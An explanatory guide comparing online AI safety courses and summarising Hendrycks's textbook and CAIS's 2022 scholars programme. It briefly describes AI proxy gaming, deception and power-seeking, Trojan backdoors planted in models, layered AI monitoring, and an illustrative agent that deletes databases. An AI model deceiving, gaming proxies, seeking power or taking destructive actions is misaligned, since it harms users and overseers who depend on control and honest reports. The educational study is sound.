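# Online introductions to AI safety other than BlueDot Impact's courses

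## What is a structured introduction to AI safety, and why are there several?

AI safety is the study and practice of preventing serious harm from AI systems, including misuse, accidents and loss of control. People in the field publish mostly in research papers, blog posts and recorded talks, many of which assume knowledge of earlier ones. A structured introduction guides newcomers through a selection of this material, or a textbook written for the purpose, in a set order. Most newcomers who take an introductory course online first come across BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, and the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) have each published a textbook, and other groups run courses based on those books or their own syllabuses.

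In May 2026 the AISafety.com directory *Self-study* listed 24 curricula and reading lists, from a 75-minute set of recorded talks to a mathematics-heavy reading list on a single research agenda. Someone using such a list still has to decide where to begin, guess which items depend on others, and keep going without anyone expecting them to. A course sets the order and pace. Many courses also run in cohorts, whose members start and finish on the same dates and meet in small groups, each with a facilitator who leads discussion but does not lecture or grade. Those who finish usually get a certificate, which mostly records attendance and effort. According to CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses*, groups that teach from its textbook commonly require participants to attend at least 80% of sessions, do the reading, join in discussion, and submit a final project or equivalent. A self-paced course, taken alone,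 sets the order but has no fixed dates or group.

### The 2021 template

The format that most of these courses copy or react against developed in Cambridge, England. In late 2020 the only regular AI safety activity there was a group that met to discuss a paper or blog post. Nobody had decided whether members needed to know machine learning, so people arrived with very different backgrounds. Keen newcomers couldn't follow the discussions and stopped coming, while experienced members learned little. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, offered to put together a curriculum. Ten leaders of local AI safety groups tried it between January and March 2021, in two cohorts of five, partly to prepare to lead groups in later rounds.

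EA Cambridge, a local effective altruism group, then ran a much larger round that summer under the name AGI Safety Fundamentals. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.) The main organiser expected around 50 applications and received roughly 260. The team accepted 168 participants and had 28 facilitators. In mid-July Ngo gave a talk on machine learning for those who needed one. For the next seven weeks, each participant read for about two hours a week and joined a weekly 1.5-hour video call with a facilitator and a group of about five. The planned load was therefore 3.5 hours a week, but participants who answered the closing survey reported an average of 4.8. Cohorts interested in governance replaced the last three weeks of the main syllabus with a short policy syllabus. An optional project phase followed, with around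 ten hours of self-directed work over four weeks and a closing discussion.

The design was easy to copy. Ngo's syllabus was a curated list of existing papers, posts and videos by different authors, so another group could use it without writing anything. The facilitators did not have to be senior researchers either. By the organisers' rough sorting, 11 of the 28 had the machine learning background of a computer science undergraduate, and only four had a PhD or professional experience in machine learning. Facilitators worked from a guide with discussion prompts and could attend a one-hour training workshop. The organisers put more effort into forming the groups. They ranked participants by safety knowledge, technical skill and career stage, and put people with similar rankings together.

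By the early 2023 round, the same team was working under the name BlueDot Impact and had lengthened the course. Its notice for that round, *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, describes eight weeks of readings and discussions plus a four-week project. The course later became known as AI Safety Fundamentals, or AISF. Student groups adapted it to the time they had. The *Spring 2025 AI Safety Fellowship* at Northwestern University took most of its material from AISF but cut the course to six weeks, each with an hour of reading and an hour of discussion. MIT's student group, MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), keeps the old name and the eight weeks, but its *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) involves no work outside the weekly meetings. The amount of reading varies, but nearly all versions keep the small group with a facilitator.

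### What BlueDot offers now

BlueDot has since split the single course into several. It recommends starting with *AGI Strategy*, which takes 25 hours, either in five days or over five weeks. Each day or week consists of three hours of reading and writing and a two-hour video discussion among about eight peers, led by someone BlueDot describes as an AI safety expert. The course is free and ends with a certificate. *Technical AI Safety* has the same format but takes 30 hours, over six days or six weeks. It covers the main research areas for people who already know roughly how developers train a language model. BlueDot also has parallel courses on governance and biosecurity. The old project phase is now a separate 30-hour "project sprint" with a mentor, which BlueDot recommends taking after the technical course. *The Future of AI* is a self-paced course of about 90 minutes for people who want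 only a first look. BlueDot gives different figures on its own pages for the number of people it has trained, ranging from 5,000 to 12,000. The figures probably date from different times, and BlueDot does not say who counts as trained.

### Why others built alternatives

The most practical reason is a shortage of places. Anyone can read BlueDot's materials online, but joining a discussion group requires a successful application, and BlueDot Impact's *Is the AGI Strategy course right for you* warns that the organisation rejects more than half of applicants. The AI Safety Atlas team, which produces CeSIA's textbook, gave a lower acceptance rate in a funding application on Manifund, a site where projects seek grants, with about 200 accepted out of more than 1,200. That team was seeking money, and its figure describes an earlier period, but both figures suggest that applicants outnumber places.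 The cause is probably a shortage of facilitators, which the 2021 organisers already expected.

The European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) responded with AI Safety Collab, a programme that handles applications, scheduling and facilitator training centrally, so a small local group only has to recruit participants and find people to lead discussions. ENAIS's *AI Safety Collab 2025 Summer* presents this as a way to widen access alongside BlueDot. The programme does not remove the shortage. The organisers of the round announced in ENAIS's *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter* had no money to pay facilitators and relied on volunteers.

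A lack of places explains why there are more courses, but not why their content differs. BlueDot Impact (2026) lets anyone run its curricula without asking, provided they credit the source and use their own branding, so a group that only wanted to offer more places could have used those. Groups that wrote new material had other complaints. The Atlas team, for example, argued that posts and papers written for insiders assume background that newcomers lack, and set out to replace them with one continuous text.

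The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) created a course to fill gaps it saw in the existing introductions. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* called Ngo's curriculum the best resource for a conceptual overview, but listed three things that were missing. No course introduced experimental research on machine learning systems. None had the lectures, readings and assignments of a normal university course, which made it harder for professors to adopt one. The third gap, which CAIS thought perhaps the most important, was that most existing resources assumed a reader unusually open to the idea that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. Machine learning researchers could not be expected to share that openness at the start.

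CAIS later took a still broader approach. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, by its director (Hendrycks, 2024), treats safety as a problem for society as a whole and draws on engineering and economics as well as machine learning. According to AISIG's *Courses*, this student group in Groningen, the Netherlands, taught the older AISF course to more than 40 students over two years, then switched to the CAIS course for 2024–2025. The organisers wanted to go beyond control and misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) to malicious use, accidents and excessive dependence on AI. They wrote this before teaching the new course, so it is evidence of what they wanted, not of how well the change worked. The gap in scope has since narrowed, as the unit on harms in BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* now covers authoritarianism and biological misuse as well as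 loss of control.

The last reason is that different people need different courses. BlueDot looks for applicants who are ready to act, including professionals who want to redirect their skills. CAIS has sought academics in particular disciplines. *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals* (Edson, 2025) is a message to a political science mailing list recruiting for CAIS's online course. The Atlas team intended the core of its book for future engineers and researchers. Language and place matter too, and the groups CeSIA lists as having taught from the Atlas include a Russian-speaking one and others in Hungary, India, Norway and Latin America.

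### Five points of comparison

Two courses can share a title and most of their vocabulary and still differ a good deal. The differences fall under five heads.

A course's framing is what it teaches could go wrong, and how much of that a student has to accept at the outset. BlueDot's main course opens with the race to build AGI. MAIA's opens with trends in AI capabilities and moves quickly to misalignment. The CAIS textbook opens with a survey of four categories of catastrophic risk, one of which is rogue AI.

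Breadth is the range of subjects a course covers. It has to be considered alongside the course's hours, because a course that adds economics or law without adding weeks has less time for each technical method. MAIA devotes one of its eight weekly topics to governance and four to the technical side of alignment, oversight and testing.

A course may use curated readings, a single textbook, or recorded lectures. The choice affects how much students must piece together alone and how easily the designers can update the course, since replacing a link takes less work than rewriting a chapter.

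Facilitation covers whether a course has a live group, how large the group is, and who leads it. The leader of a "facilitated" course can be a paid specialist or a volunteer who took the same course a year earlier.

Audience means both the people a course is designed for and the people it admits, who may differ. BlueDot asks for no particular qualifications for AGI Strategy, but it selects participants, so the course is less open than a textbook that anyone may read, even one with harder prerequisites.

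### The main courses in late 2026

Availability changes from season to season. AI Safety Collab taught an Atlas-based introduction from 26 January to 1 March 2026, but by autumn its organisers had turned to the *Better Futures Fellowship*, a nine-week programme on how to make the long-term future go well. According to the announcement, *Applications Open*, the fellowship is not an introductory course and applicants should already have relevant background. The latest known cohort of the facilitated CAIS course, AI Safety, Ethics and Society (AISES), ended on 1 February 2026, and CAIS also offers a free abridged version on Coursera. CAIS has also run its machine learning course live, as in the *Intro to ML Safety virtual program*, and the lectures remain available for private study. MAIA accepted applications for its summer online edition until 22 May 2026. The shortest course from an AI company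 is Google DeepMind's *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team*, which has recorded talks and exercises.

A newcomer who wants a live online group this winter therefore has fewer options than there are courses. BlueDot is the only provider here that is clearly still forming introductory groups.

| Course | Provider | Length | Weekly hours | Format | Prerequisites | Cost | Running in late 2026? |
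|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Strategy | BlueDot Impact | 5 weeks or 5 days | 5 (or 5 a day) | Live groups of about 8 | None, but selective | Free | Yes |
| Technical AI Safety | BlueDot Impact | 6 weeks or 6 days | About 5 (or 5 a day) | Live groups of about 8 | Basics of how language models are trained | Free | Yes |
| The Future of AI | BlueDot Impact | 90 minutes | Own pace | Self-paced | None | Free | Yes |
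| AISES, facilitated | CAIS, as announced by Edson | 13 weeks, including a project | About 5 | Online cohort | None for the textbook | Free | Latest known cohort ended February 2026 |
| Introduction to AI Safety | CAIS, developed from the book by Hendrycks | 3 modules | Own pace | Coursera | None stated | Free | Yes |
| Introduction to ML Safety | Center for AI Safety | 8 weeks when run live | Not stated | Lectures and assignments | Deep learning | Free materials | Materials only |
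| AI Safety Atlas | CeSIA | Full textbook | Own pace | Online text; some groups teach from it | Some technical background for the core chapters | Free | Yes, as a book |
| AI Safety Collab | ENAIS | Orientation week plus 4 weeks | Not stated | Live groups of 5–10 | Not stated | Not stated | Latest known introductory round ended March 2026 |
| AI Safety Fundamentals | MAIA | 8 weeks | One meeting, no outside work | Small groups with teaching assistants | None stated; starts with machine learning basics | Not stated | Online edition ran in summer |
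| AGI safety short course | Google DeepMind | 75 minutes | Own pace | Recorded talks and exercises | None stated | Free | Yes, as recordings |

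## What does the Center for AI Safety's textbook teach?

Dan Hendrycks wrote *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* for people who may not have studied AI or philosophy. The book is about 500 pages long, but it uses formulas in only a few places, and readers can choose which chapters to read. CAIS put the text online in 2024, and the print edition from CRC Press is dated 2025. The publisher aims it at advanced undergraduates and postgraduates taking courses in AI safety, ethics or policy.

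Hendrycks is a machine learning researcher who created MMLU, a widely used test of language models, but he devotes most of the book to other disciplines. In the introduction, he says that most people think about AI risk using assumptions they have never spelled out. He wants to replace these with explicit models that other fields have long used. According to *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), the Center for AI Safety's announcement of the book, the same models should help in reasoning about individual people, companies, states and AI systems.

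Hendrycks concentrates on large and sometimes irreversible threats from advanced systems. He leaves out many present harms, such as misinformation, privacy breaches and environmental damage, because other authors already cover them well.

### Three parts and eight chapters

| Part | Chapter | Main subjects | Pages, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and Societal-Scale Risks | 1. Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks | Four sources of risk | 48 |
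| | 2. Artificial Intelligence Fundamentals | Machine learning, deep learning, scaling laws | 63 |
| Safety | 3. Single-Agent Safety | Monitoring, robustness, alignment | 61 |
| | 4. Safety Engineering | Risk equations, safe design, accident models, rare disasters | 62 |
| | 5. Complex Systems | Emergent behaviour, unintended effects of interventions | 41 |
| Ethics and Society | 6. Beneficial AI and Machine Ethics | Law, fairness, economics, wellbeing, moral uncertainty | 79 |
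| | 7. Collective Action Problems | Game theory, cooperation, conflict, evolution | 84 |
| | 8. Governance | Access to AI; company, national and international rules; control of computing power | 49 |

The textbook's first part explains why AI is a cause for concern and how current systems work. The second covers how to make AI systems, and the organisations that build them, safer. The third considers what AI systems should do if they can be made safe, and how rival developers or countries can agree on that.

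The ethics chapter has a practical purpose, because anyone who gives an AI system a goal has to decide, for instance, whether it should follow what people choose, what they say they want, or what they would want if they were better informed. When moral theories disagree, Hendrycks suggests a "moral parliament", in which simulated representatives of different theories or groups negotiate and vote, and the system acts on the result. The safety engineering chapter uses the same idea as an example of redundancy, meaning backup parts that keep one failure from causing an accident. In the parliament, a theory that gives a bizarre answer in an extreme case cannot decide alone. Online appendices contain further material on subjects such as utility functions and reinforcement learning.

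### Four sources of catastrophic risk

The opening chapter sorts risks by cause. Malicious use is intentional, an AI race comes from the environment developers work in, organizational risks are accidental, and the danger of rogue AIs comes from the technology itself. The same kind of disaster can have different causes. An engineered virus might come from terrorists with an AI assistant, from a military laboratory hurrying to keep up with a rival, or from a laboratory with poor safety habits, and each case would need a different remedy.

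Hendrycks starts his discussion of malicious use with the Aum Shinrikyo cult, which released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 13 people. He cites an estimate that 30,000 people now have the skill and equipment to create new pathogens, and expects AI to raise that number greatly. He also describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-discovery system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it designed 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, though an attacker would still have to make and deliver them. Malicious use also covers governments, which could use AI surveillance and censorship to hold on to power indefinitely. Hendrycks recognises that keeping powerful AI in a few trusted hands may reduce terrorism but make tyranny easier.

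The section on AI races covers companies and armed forces. Hendrycks writes that military leaders might accept a 10% chance of human extinction if they thought the alternative was a 99% chance of losing a war. His commercial examples include the Ford Pinto, which Ford planned to design and build in only 25 months and sold with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. He regards failure to coordinate and stop AI races as the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, a different emphasis from that of an introduction built around misalignment.

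He then extends the argument to evolution. Natural selection operates wherever things vary, pass on their characteristics and spread at different rates, and AI systems meet all three conditions. Hendrycks expects competition to favour "selfish" systems, meaning ones whose traits expand AI's influence at people's expense, whether or not the systems intend anything. By this definition, a system that puts many people out of work is selfish. One objection is that people choose which systems to build, much as breeders choose which dogs to breed. Hendrycks replies that competition leaves developers little real choice, and cites OpenAI's move in 2019 from a nonprofit to a company with capped profits. That move shows that a developer needed money, but it is weaker evidence that developers cannot select for safety, because customers and regulators also affect which products survive.

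Organizational risks can lead to accidents even without an enemy or a rival. The Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, when the space race had largely faded. In an AI example, OpenAI researchers accidentally reversed the sign of a training reward while tidying their code, and a model meant to write uplifting text was trained overnight to write hateful and sexually explicit text. Hendrycks recommends habits from industries that run dangerous machinery, including reporting near misses and thinking like an attacker. These habits can fail. In a fictional example, a company's chief risk officer warns that its model could help hackers, but the other executives proceed because the last release "turned out to be fine".

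Hendrycks also criticises some of what developers call safety research, and says that companies that exaggerate their safety work are "safetywashing". Training a model on users' preferences makes it less offensive but also more capable, and therefore more dangerous in other ways. He wants researchers to measure both effects and show that safety has improved relative to general capability. Some useful work would fail this demanding standard, since a method can make a product safer for today's users while also making it more capable.

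The last category, rogue AIs, covers systems that pursue goals against human interests. Hendrycks discusses proxy gaming (scoring well on a measurable substitute for the real goal), goal drift, power-seeking and deception. He says these mechanisms are more speculative than the other hazards. Putting them last suits the sceptical readers whom CAIS thought earlier introductions had neglected. Someone who doubts that software could seek power can still take the first three categories seriously.

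The categories correspond loosely to later chapters: malicious use to governance, races to collective action, organizational risks to safety engineering, and rogue AIs to single-agent safety. Hendrycks acknowledges that the match is imperfect.

### Safety beyond the model

The book's central choice is to look at organisations and whole societies as well as the AI system, and the safety engineering chapter makes the clearest case for this. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 because sensors in its legs registered the unfolding of the legs as a landing, and the software switched off the thrusters too early. Every part worked as designed, so testing the parts separately would not have revealed the problem.

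In a more everyday example, guests keep spilling drinks at an event. The organiser could ask the clumsiest guests to be careful, but a bigger room or a shorter guest list would probably work better. Hendrycks applies the same reasoning to autonomous weapons. Using fewer of them might reduce the danger from a rogue system more than adding safeguards to each one.

The textbook's sources are mostly from outside AI. In *Safety Engineering*, Hendrycks (2024) recommends Nancy Leveson on designing safer systems, Charles Perrow on why complex systems have accidents, and Nassim Taleb on rare events that nobody predicted. The chapter sets out eight design principles, one of which is to give each person or program only the access it needs. Hendrycks also mentions drawbacks. A system that keeps learning after release can correct its mistakes, but it can also pick up bad behaviour, as the chatbot Tay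 did in the 16 hours before Microsoft took it offline in 2016.

This approach also changes the goal to making catastrophic risk negligible, for instance by bringing the chance of an existential catastrophe below 0.01% per century. Hendrycks dislikes talk of "solving the alignment problem" because it suggests that a perfect solution exists and may distract people from imperfect measures that would help a lot. Someone who expects humanity not to recover from the first serious failure of a superhuman system could answer that partial protection against such a failure is worth little. The two positions may be closer than they sound, since a risk that low would require extremely reliable control of such a system.

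### Breaking a risk into parts

The simplest risk equation in the book multiplies the probability of an accident by its severity. A volcano that is almost certain to erupt poses little risk if nobody lives nearby. Hendrycks then adds two factors that describe the people or things in danger:

Risk = probability × severity × exposure × vulnerability

The textbook explains the terms using the example of a slippery floor. Probability is the chance that someone who walks on the floor will slip, and severity depends on how hard the floor is. Exposure depends on how many people cross it and how long it stays wet. Vulnerability is how easily those people get hurt, which depends on factors such as age and bone density. A system's total risk is the sum of the risks from its separate hazards.

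The book gives no numbers for this equation, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose a company has an AI agent that carries out 1,000 tasks a week on live databases. On each task, the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deleting a database. Losing one without a backup costs $100,000, and half the databases have no backup. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.001 × $100,000 × 0.5, or $50,000 a week.

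The company moves 900 of the tasks to test copies, which cuts exposure to 100 tasks and the expected loss to $5,000. It also backs up more databases, so that only a tenth lack protection, and the expected loss falls to $1,000. The risk is now a fiftieth of the original, although the agent is as error-prone as before. The example helps explain why Hendrycks wants people to look beyond the model. He also connects the equation to technical research, in which robustness reduces vulnerability, monitoring reduces exposure, and control reduces the probability and severity of the hazard.

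Hendrycks says the equation is not meant to be mathematically rigorous. One problem is that its factors can affect each other. Staff who know that backups exist may check the agent's work less carefully, which makes an accident more likely. Another problem arises when the equation includes a fifth factor, ability to cope, which divides the others. If recovery is impossible, that factor approaches zero and the risk becomes astronomically large. This expresses why extinction is different from other losses, but it doesn't help decide which of two extinction risks deserves more money.

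### Nines of reliability

Percentages make reliable systems look more alike than they are. Engineers therefore count the nines in a system's reliability, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. The number of nines is k = −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the chance that a single use goes well. A system that works half the time has about 0.3 nines.

The table shows what this means over 1,000 uses, assuming each use has the same chance of failure and that one failure does not affect the next.

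| Reliability | Nines | Average failures in 1,000 uses | Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 uses | Average uses to first failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 100 | Practically certain | 10 |
| 99% | 2 | 10 | 99.996% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1 | 63% | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 4 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 10,000 |

Raising a system's reliability from 99% to 99.9% removes nine out of ten failures, while raising it from 50% to 75% removes only half, even though the second is a much larger gain in percentage points. Even at 99.9%, a system that runs 1,000 times will probably fail at least once, which is tolerable for a spelling checker but could be disastrous for a weapon. Hendrycks points out that the number of nines measures only how often a system fails, not how much damage a failure does.

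He argues that if one failure would destroy civilisation, an extra nine of reliability makes civilisation's expected lifespan ten times longer. This would be true if the system were the only threat and its failure rate stayed constant over time. With other threats, the gain would be smaller.

Hendrycks also uses nines to explain why several imperfect defences can be better than one. In the "Swiss cheese" model, each defence is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. If every layer stops 90% of the dangers that reach it, each adds a nine, so three layers let through one danger in 1,000. For an AI system, his layers are training it to refuse harmful requests, giving it an "artificial conscience", and monitoring it with other AI systems.

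The calculation holds only if later layers are good at catching what earlier ones miss. Suppose the first layer lets through 10% of harmful requests, and the second catches only half of those because they are so well disguised. Two layers then let through 5% instead of 1%, which is about 1.3 nines of reliability. Hendrycks warns that layers can interact. A few pages later he says that safety engineers largely consider this family of models too simple for complex systems, so a reader who stops at the Swiss cheese model will come away overconfident.

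### Why two developers race

The chapter on collective action explains how sensible decisions by each party can leave everyone worse off. It begins with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each do better by informing on the other, although both would get shorter sentences if neither did. Hendrycks applies this to companies that delayed their chatbots over safety concerns and then hurried them out after rivals released theirs.

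The same structure applies to two developers, A and B, who can each take time for safety tests or rush a product to market. The payoffs below are illustrative, with A's listed first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B takes time | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes time** | 3, 3 | −2, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, −2 | 1, 1 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by waiting. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and loses 2 by waiting. A should therefore rush whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both rush and get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by waiting. Game theorists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium, because neither side can do better by changing its own decision alone. Better intelligence does not help, since both developers already understand the situation perfectly.

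One remedy is to change the payoffs. Suppose a regulator penalizes rushing by 2 points. A developer whose rival takes time will prefer to take time as well (3 points against 2), but one that expects its rival to rush will still rush (−1 against −2). With this penalty, the two need some way to trust each other. A penalty of 4 makes taking time the better choice for a developer whatever its rival does. Hendrycks makes the first of these points with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a criminal gang punishes informers.

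Repeated interaction can also help, because each side can punish the other for rushing in the previous round. This works less well when both sides know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a betrayal in that round, so both sides betray, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round. A developer that expects the winner of the AI race to gain a permanent lead may think it is already in the final round.

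Hendrycks also gives a more dramatic model, in which two competitors bid the amount of risk they will tolerate and the higher bidder wins unless catastrophe strikes. In this model, they accept a 33% chance of catastrophe. A simple calculation gives the same figure if the two are equally likely to win and think catastrophe exactly as bad as winning is good. At a risk of one third, each has an equal chance of winning, losing the race and catastrophe, so the expected gain is zero. If they think catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good, the break-even risk falls to about 5%. Hendrycks calls it a toy model and justifies the 33% figure by arguing that market pressure can make companies value the prize almost as much as survival, which is the assumption a sceptic should question.

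The payoff table has a similar weakness. If a bad release would ruin a company's reputation, 4 is too high a reward for rushing and the dilemma may disappear. The table also leaves out everyone except the developers. Hendrycks notes the same omission in his example of two shopkeepers, whose price war hurts them but gives customers lower prices. The public might benefit from getting useful AI sooner, but would also bear much of the harm from an accident.

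### What the breadth costs

Chapter 3 of the textbook covers monitoring, robustness and alignment, which are all large research fields, in about an eighth of the book's pages. Its subsection on approaches to transparency, or ways of seeing what happens inside a model, is about five pages long, while the ethics chapter has about seven pages on happiness. Eight of the nine headings under alignment concern deception or the pursuit of power, and only the last, which is about two pages long, covers techniques for controlling AI systems. Half the weeks in MAIA's course cover such technical subjects.

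A reader could therefore finish the book able to explain why a company might neglect safety, but with little idea how to test whether a particular model is deceptive. Future technical researchers will need another course. The book suits lawyers and political scientists better, because they can start with ideas from their own field and see how these apply to AI. The general frameworks should also stay useful for longer than the examples of AI behaviour, many of which date from 2023 or earlier.

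### How people have received it

The publisher printed three endorsements from academics. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, praised the book for explaining both the technical challenges and the coordination problems. David Krueger, then at Cambridge, called it a must-read. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, considered it the most comprehensive statement of the case for catastrophic risk and recommended it "even if you disagree with some of Hendrycks' arguments".

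Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, so these show that respected researchers were willing to recommend this one, but they are weak evidence of how well it teaches. In *AI Safety & Society Textbook*, a message to a mailing list on AI ethics, Smith (2025) mentioned two of the endorsements and said that more than 500 people had studied the book in CAIS's virtual course, which is a measure of use rather than teaching quality.

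Independent reviews of the finished book are hard to find. The closest is *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, an oil and gas engineer's review of Hendrycks's earlier, more technical course. The engineer found the safety engineering approach especially valuable but had never worked in machine learning, and so was better placed to judge whether Hendrycks describes industrial safety well than whether its methods will work on neural networks. Hendrycks writes in the textbook's opening chapter that nuclear engineers work from well-established theory while AI developers do not fully understand what they have built, which is a reason to doubt that the methods will carry over.

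## How has the Center for AI Safety taught its courses, and to whom?

CAIS was teaching two years before it published its textbook. In the summer of 2022 it paid undergraduates to study machine learning almost full-time. It then taught people who already knew deep learning, followed by people with no technical background, and by October 2026 it was offering a free Coursera course that anyone can take alone. Over those four years, its courses came to require much less time, and CAIS published much less detail about how they went. The best evidence therefore concerns the oldest programme, which CAIS seems to have run only once.

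### A paid summer for undergraduates

CAIS created ML Safety Scholars, a fully remote programme, for undergraduates who might go into AI safety research but had not necessarily studied machine learning (ML). Applicants needed calculus, some programming, and either linear algebra or introductory statistics. *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* reports that CAIS received more than 450 applications and admitted just over 100 students. Thomas Woodside, who managed the programme, wrote most of the retrospective for people who might run another, which may be why it is unusually frank about mistakes.

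The first two weeks covered general machine learning, with lectures and assignments from MIT. The next three covered deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks, mostly with university material from Michigan and New York. Three weeks on safety followed, with lectures by Hendrycks, and then an optional final project. CAIS expected students to cover about three weeks of ordinary university lectures each week. It planned for the course to last nine weeks, but it took ten.

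All the lectures were free online or soon would be, so a determined student could have studied them without CAIS. Woodside argued that the programme was useful because studying alone is hard to keep up. CAIS supplied deadlines, other students to work with, and teaching assistants who graded assignments and together held 16 office hours a week. It also paid students who finished $4,500, or $4,000 if they skipped the final project. Most graduates said they would not have taken part without the stipend, although only five gave it as their main motive.

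### Who finished, and who left

Sixty-three students graduated and 41 dropped out, a completion rate of about 60%. Some of those who left had more than one reason.

| Reason for leaving | Students |
|---|---|
| Personal, family or health reasons | 13 |
| Wanted to spend the time on other things | 12 |
| Content harder or more time-consuming than expected | 8 |
| Had plagiarised | 8 |
| Never submitted the first assignment or contacted staff | 4 |
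| Work or school | 3 |
| Confusion after staff miscommunicated expectations | 2 |
| Unspecified | 6 |

Woodside thinks a blunter warning about the workload would have prevented many of these departures. Every applicant had ticked a box confirming they had 30 to 40 hours a week free, but many thought the figure was exaggerated. Woodside proposed telling future applicants that the work really had taken that long. The survey of graduates only partly supports that claim, since 47% reported spending more than 30 hours a week and 22% reported 20 hours or less. The time students needed must have varied widely, and the slowest, who had the most reason to leave, are probably missing from the survey.

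Women's odds of dropping out were 5.5 times men's, though this estimate is rough (80% confidence interval 2.6 to 12), and only 19% of graduates were women. Women more often left for personal, family or health reasons than men did. Woodside regretted not following up more with students who were falling behind, especially women, and not making clear that students with personal difficulties could have more time.

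The timetable made it easier for students to fall further behind. Assignments were due about a week after the week they covered, as in many university courses. University students who put off an assignment still have to attend the next lecture, but students here could put off the lectures too, and some did not start the fifth week's material until the sixth. Woodside recommends frequent deadlines that fall as soon as students should have done the work. CAIS had told students to pass every assignment, but partway through the course it let them miss two. Without that change, about six more would probably have failed to graduate in time, and the completion rate would have been nearer 55%.

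CAIS suspected 19 students of plagiarism, almost a fifth of those it had admitted. At least two appeared to have enrolled only for the money and planned to copy all their assignments. CAIS expelled them without a stipend. Others were struggling with the material, and one seemed not to know what counts as plagiarism in a programming assignment. Woodside accepts that the stipend probably encouraged cheating but thinks it was worth offering because some students could not otherwise have spent a summer studying. The suggested fix is simply to give everyone a few late days to use for any reason, so that nobody has to choose between asking for an extension and copying.

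### What the students made of it

Discussion was the weakest part. CAIS held three one-hour sessions a week, and students had to attend at least one. It had too few teaching assistants to put one in each small group, so the assistants moved between online breakout rooms. Some students got a lot from these sessions, but others were in rooms where everyone else had their cameras off and nobody would talk. Woodside decided that in future CAIS should hold discussions only if it had a facilitator for them.

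Paper summaries went much better. CAIS added them partway through, at Hendrycks's suggestion. Each time, students summarised a research paper and named one non-trivial strength and one non-trivial weakness. Many said they found papers less intimidating afterwards, and one described the exercise as "roleplaying as a researcher". The programming assignments were difficult and sometimes had bugs, but most students found them useful too.

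Deep learning was popular, with 62% of graduates rating that part very useful, but CAIS had packed too much into it. The extra material cut into the safety weeks, and Woodside estimates that students spent about two of the programme's ten weeks on safety instead of three. Woodside would drop the general machine learning weeks, which students found less useful, and spend more time on deep learning.

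In the closing survey, 44 of the 63 graduates said the programme had made them think AI safety a more important problem, and one said the reverse. Woodside would have liked to include more counterarguments, such as those of the researcher Katja Grace. All the graduates answered the survey, because CAIS withheld their stipends until they did, but none of the dropouts did. The result is also weak evidence of how such a course would affect sceptics or complete newcomers, because 90% of the graduates had already had some contact with AI safety or effective altruism. Of the graduates, 66% had read a book on AI safety, and 29% had finished AGI Safety Fundamentals or a similar reading group.

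Woodside also tested whether students' backgrounds predicted their grades, and found that earlier ML courses, advanced mathematics and a previous AI safety course did not. This may be only limited encouragement for beginners, because the analysis covered only students who graduated, and CAIS let students resubmit work they had failed. Woodside noticed that some students clearly lacked the programming experience they needed, but the analysis does not list programming experience as a factor.

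The programme was expensive for its size. Stipends for the graduates alone cost between $252,000 and $283,500, and managing the programme took Woodside at least 30 hours a week. Some of the money came from the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed that November. CAIS did not run the programme again in 2023. Lost funding may have been one reason, but the cost and administrative work alone might have discouraged a repeat.

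### Introduction to ML Safety

The safety weeks of the summer programme also served as a trial of a separate course, Introduction to ML Safety, which Hendrycks had spent eight months developing. CAIS wanted the course to reach ML researchers, including those sceptical about existential risk.

The order of topics suits such readers. After a review of deep learning, the course introduces hazard analysis, which draws on how other industries understand accidents. It then turns to four areas of research:

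- robustness, or behaving acceptably in unusual or hostile conditions
- monitoring, or spotting hazards before they grow
- alignment, which Hendrycks defines as reducing the hazards that arise when models pursue the wrong goals
- systemic safety, or using AI to improve things around it, such as an organisation's decisions and safety culture

The course covers existential risk in its own section at the end, after weeks on problems that matter even to someone who doubts that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The last assignment encourages students to judge the arguments for themselves. Most of the 2022 scholars, by contrast, had met these arguments before they applied. They also had weekly conceptual readings, including a long report by Joseph Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk.

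The coursework includes practical exercises, which the later textbook lacks. Students write code to make models more robust against attack, and they build detectors for anomalies and Trojans (hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model and can trigger). In the alignment section, they use transparency tools to look for inconsistencies in language models trained to make ethical judgements. CAIS left out research areas that did not yet involve ML experiments, so readers interested in more theoretical work would need other material.

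CAIS put the lectures and assignments online for anyone to use, planned versions at some universities for autumn 2022, and then organised virtual cohorts. *Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)* lists one from 20 February to 21 April, with readings, recorded lectures by Hendrycks, and compulsory homework and coding every week. The call for participants, *Skill up in ML for AI safety*, recommended the course to people with an ML background who wanted a career in empirical safety research. CAIS scheduled another round for 12 June to 14 August that year.

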